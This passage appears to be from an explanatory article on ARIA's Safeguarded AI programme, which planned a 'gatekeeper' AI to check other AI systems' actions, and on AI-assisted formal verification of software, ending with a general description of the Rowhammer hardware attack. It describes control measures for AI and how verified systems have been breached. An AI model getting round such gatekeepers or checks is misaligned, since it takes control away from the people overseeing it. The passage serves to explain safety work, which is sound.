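The largest attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI systems' actions against world models and safety specifications. Dalrymple hoped that a working example would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only with gatekeepers.

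ARIA funded more than twenty theory projects, many of them on mathematical languages for world models and proofs. In April 2025 it also funded nine teams to work on guarantees for safety-critical uses of AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, working on drug supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the processes they described. By December 2026 it was working with companies to build and test products.

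In late 2025 ARIA canceled a competition that would have given one organization £18 million to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems and moved the money for applications mainly to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because the programme's assumption that dangerous AI models might not become openly available had turned out to be wrong.

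Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, added in the revised plan of May 2026 that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The plan, *Safeguarded AI*, focuses on open-source tools that let AI agents write models and proofs and let people check the assumptions. Physical systems remain a later goal, and the programme ends in late 2027. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects.

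ARIA's programme has moved to the domain where a world model is easiest to write, since a processor's manufacturer publishes what each instruction is supposed to do and no such manual exists for a kitchen. These decisions don't show that physical systems are impossible to model, because ARIA stopped for other reasons before the second phase could test this.

### Proofs about software

Software verification used to take far too much work for most programs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter, Ammann wrote that verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. She also described a team that used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A person can read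 that specification in a few seconds, which isn't true of a definition of "harm".

In the largest demonstration so far, in October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Unlike such tests, a proof can cover every input. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They are too long for a person to read, but a small program can check them.

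The proofs cover the compiled code that the processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They still assume that the processor and its memory behave as described, and this assumption can fail too. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. An attack called Rowhammer uses an effect of reading memory that processor manuals don't list. A program reads the same rows of memory so often that electrical charge leaks from neighboring rows, which changes data that the program has no permission to alter.
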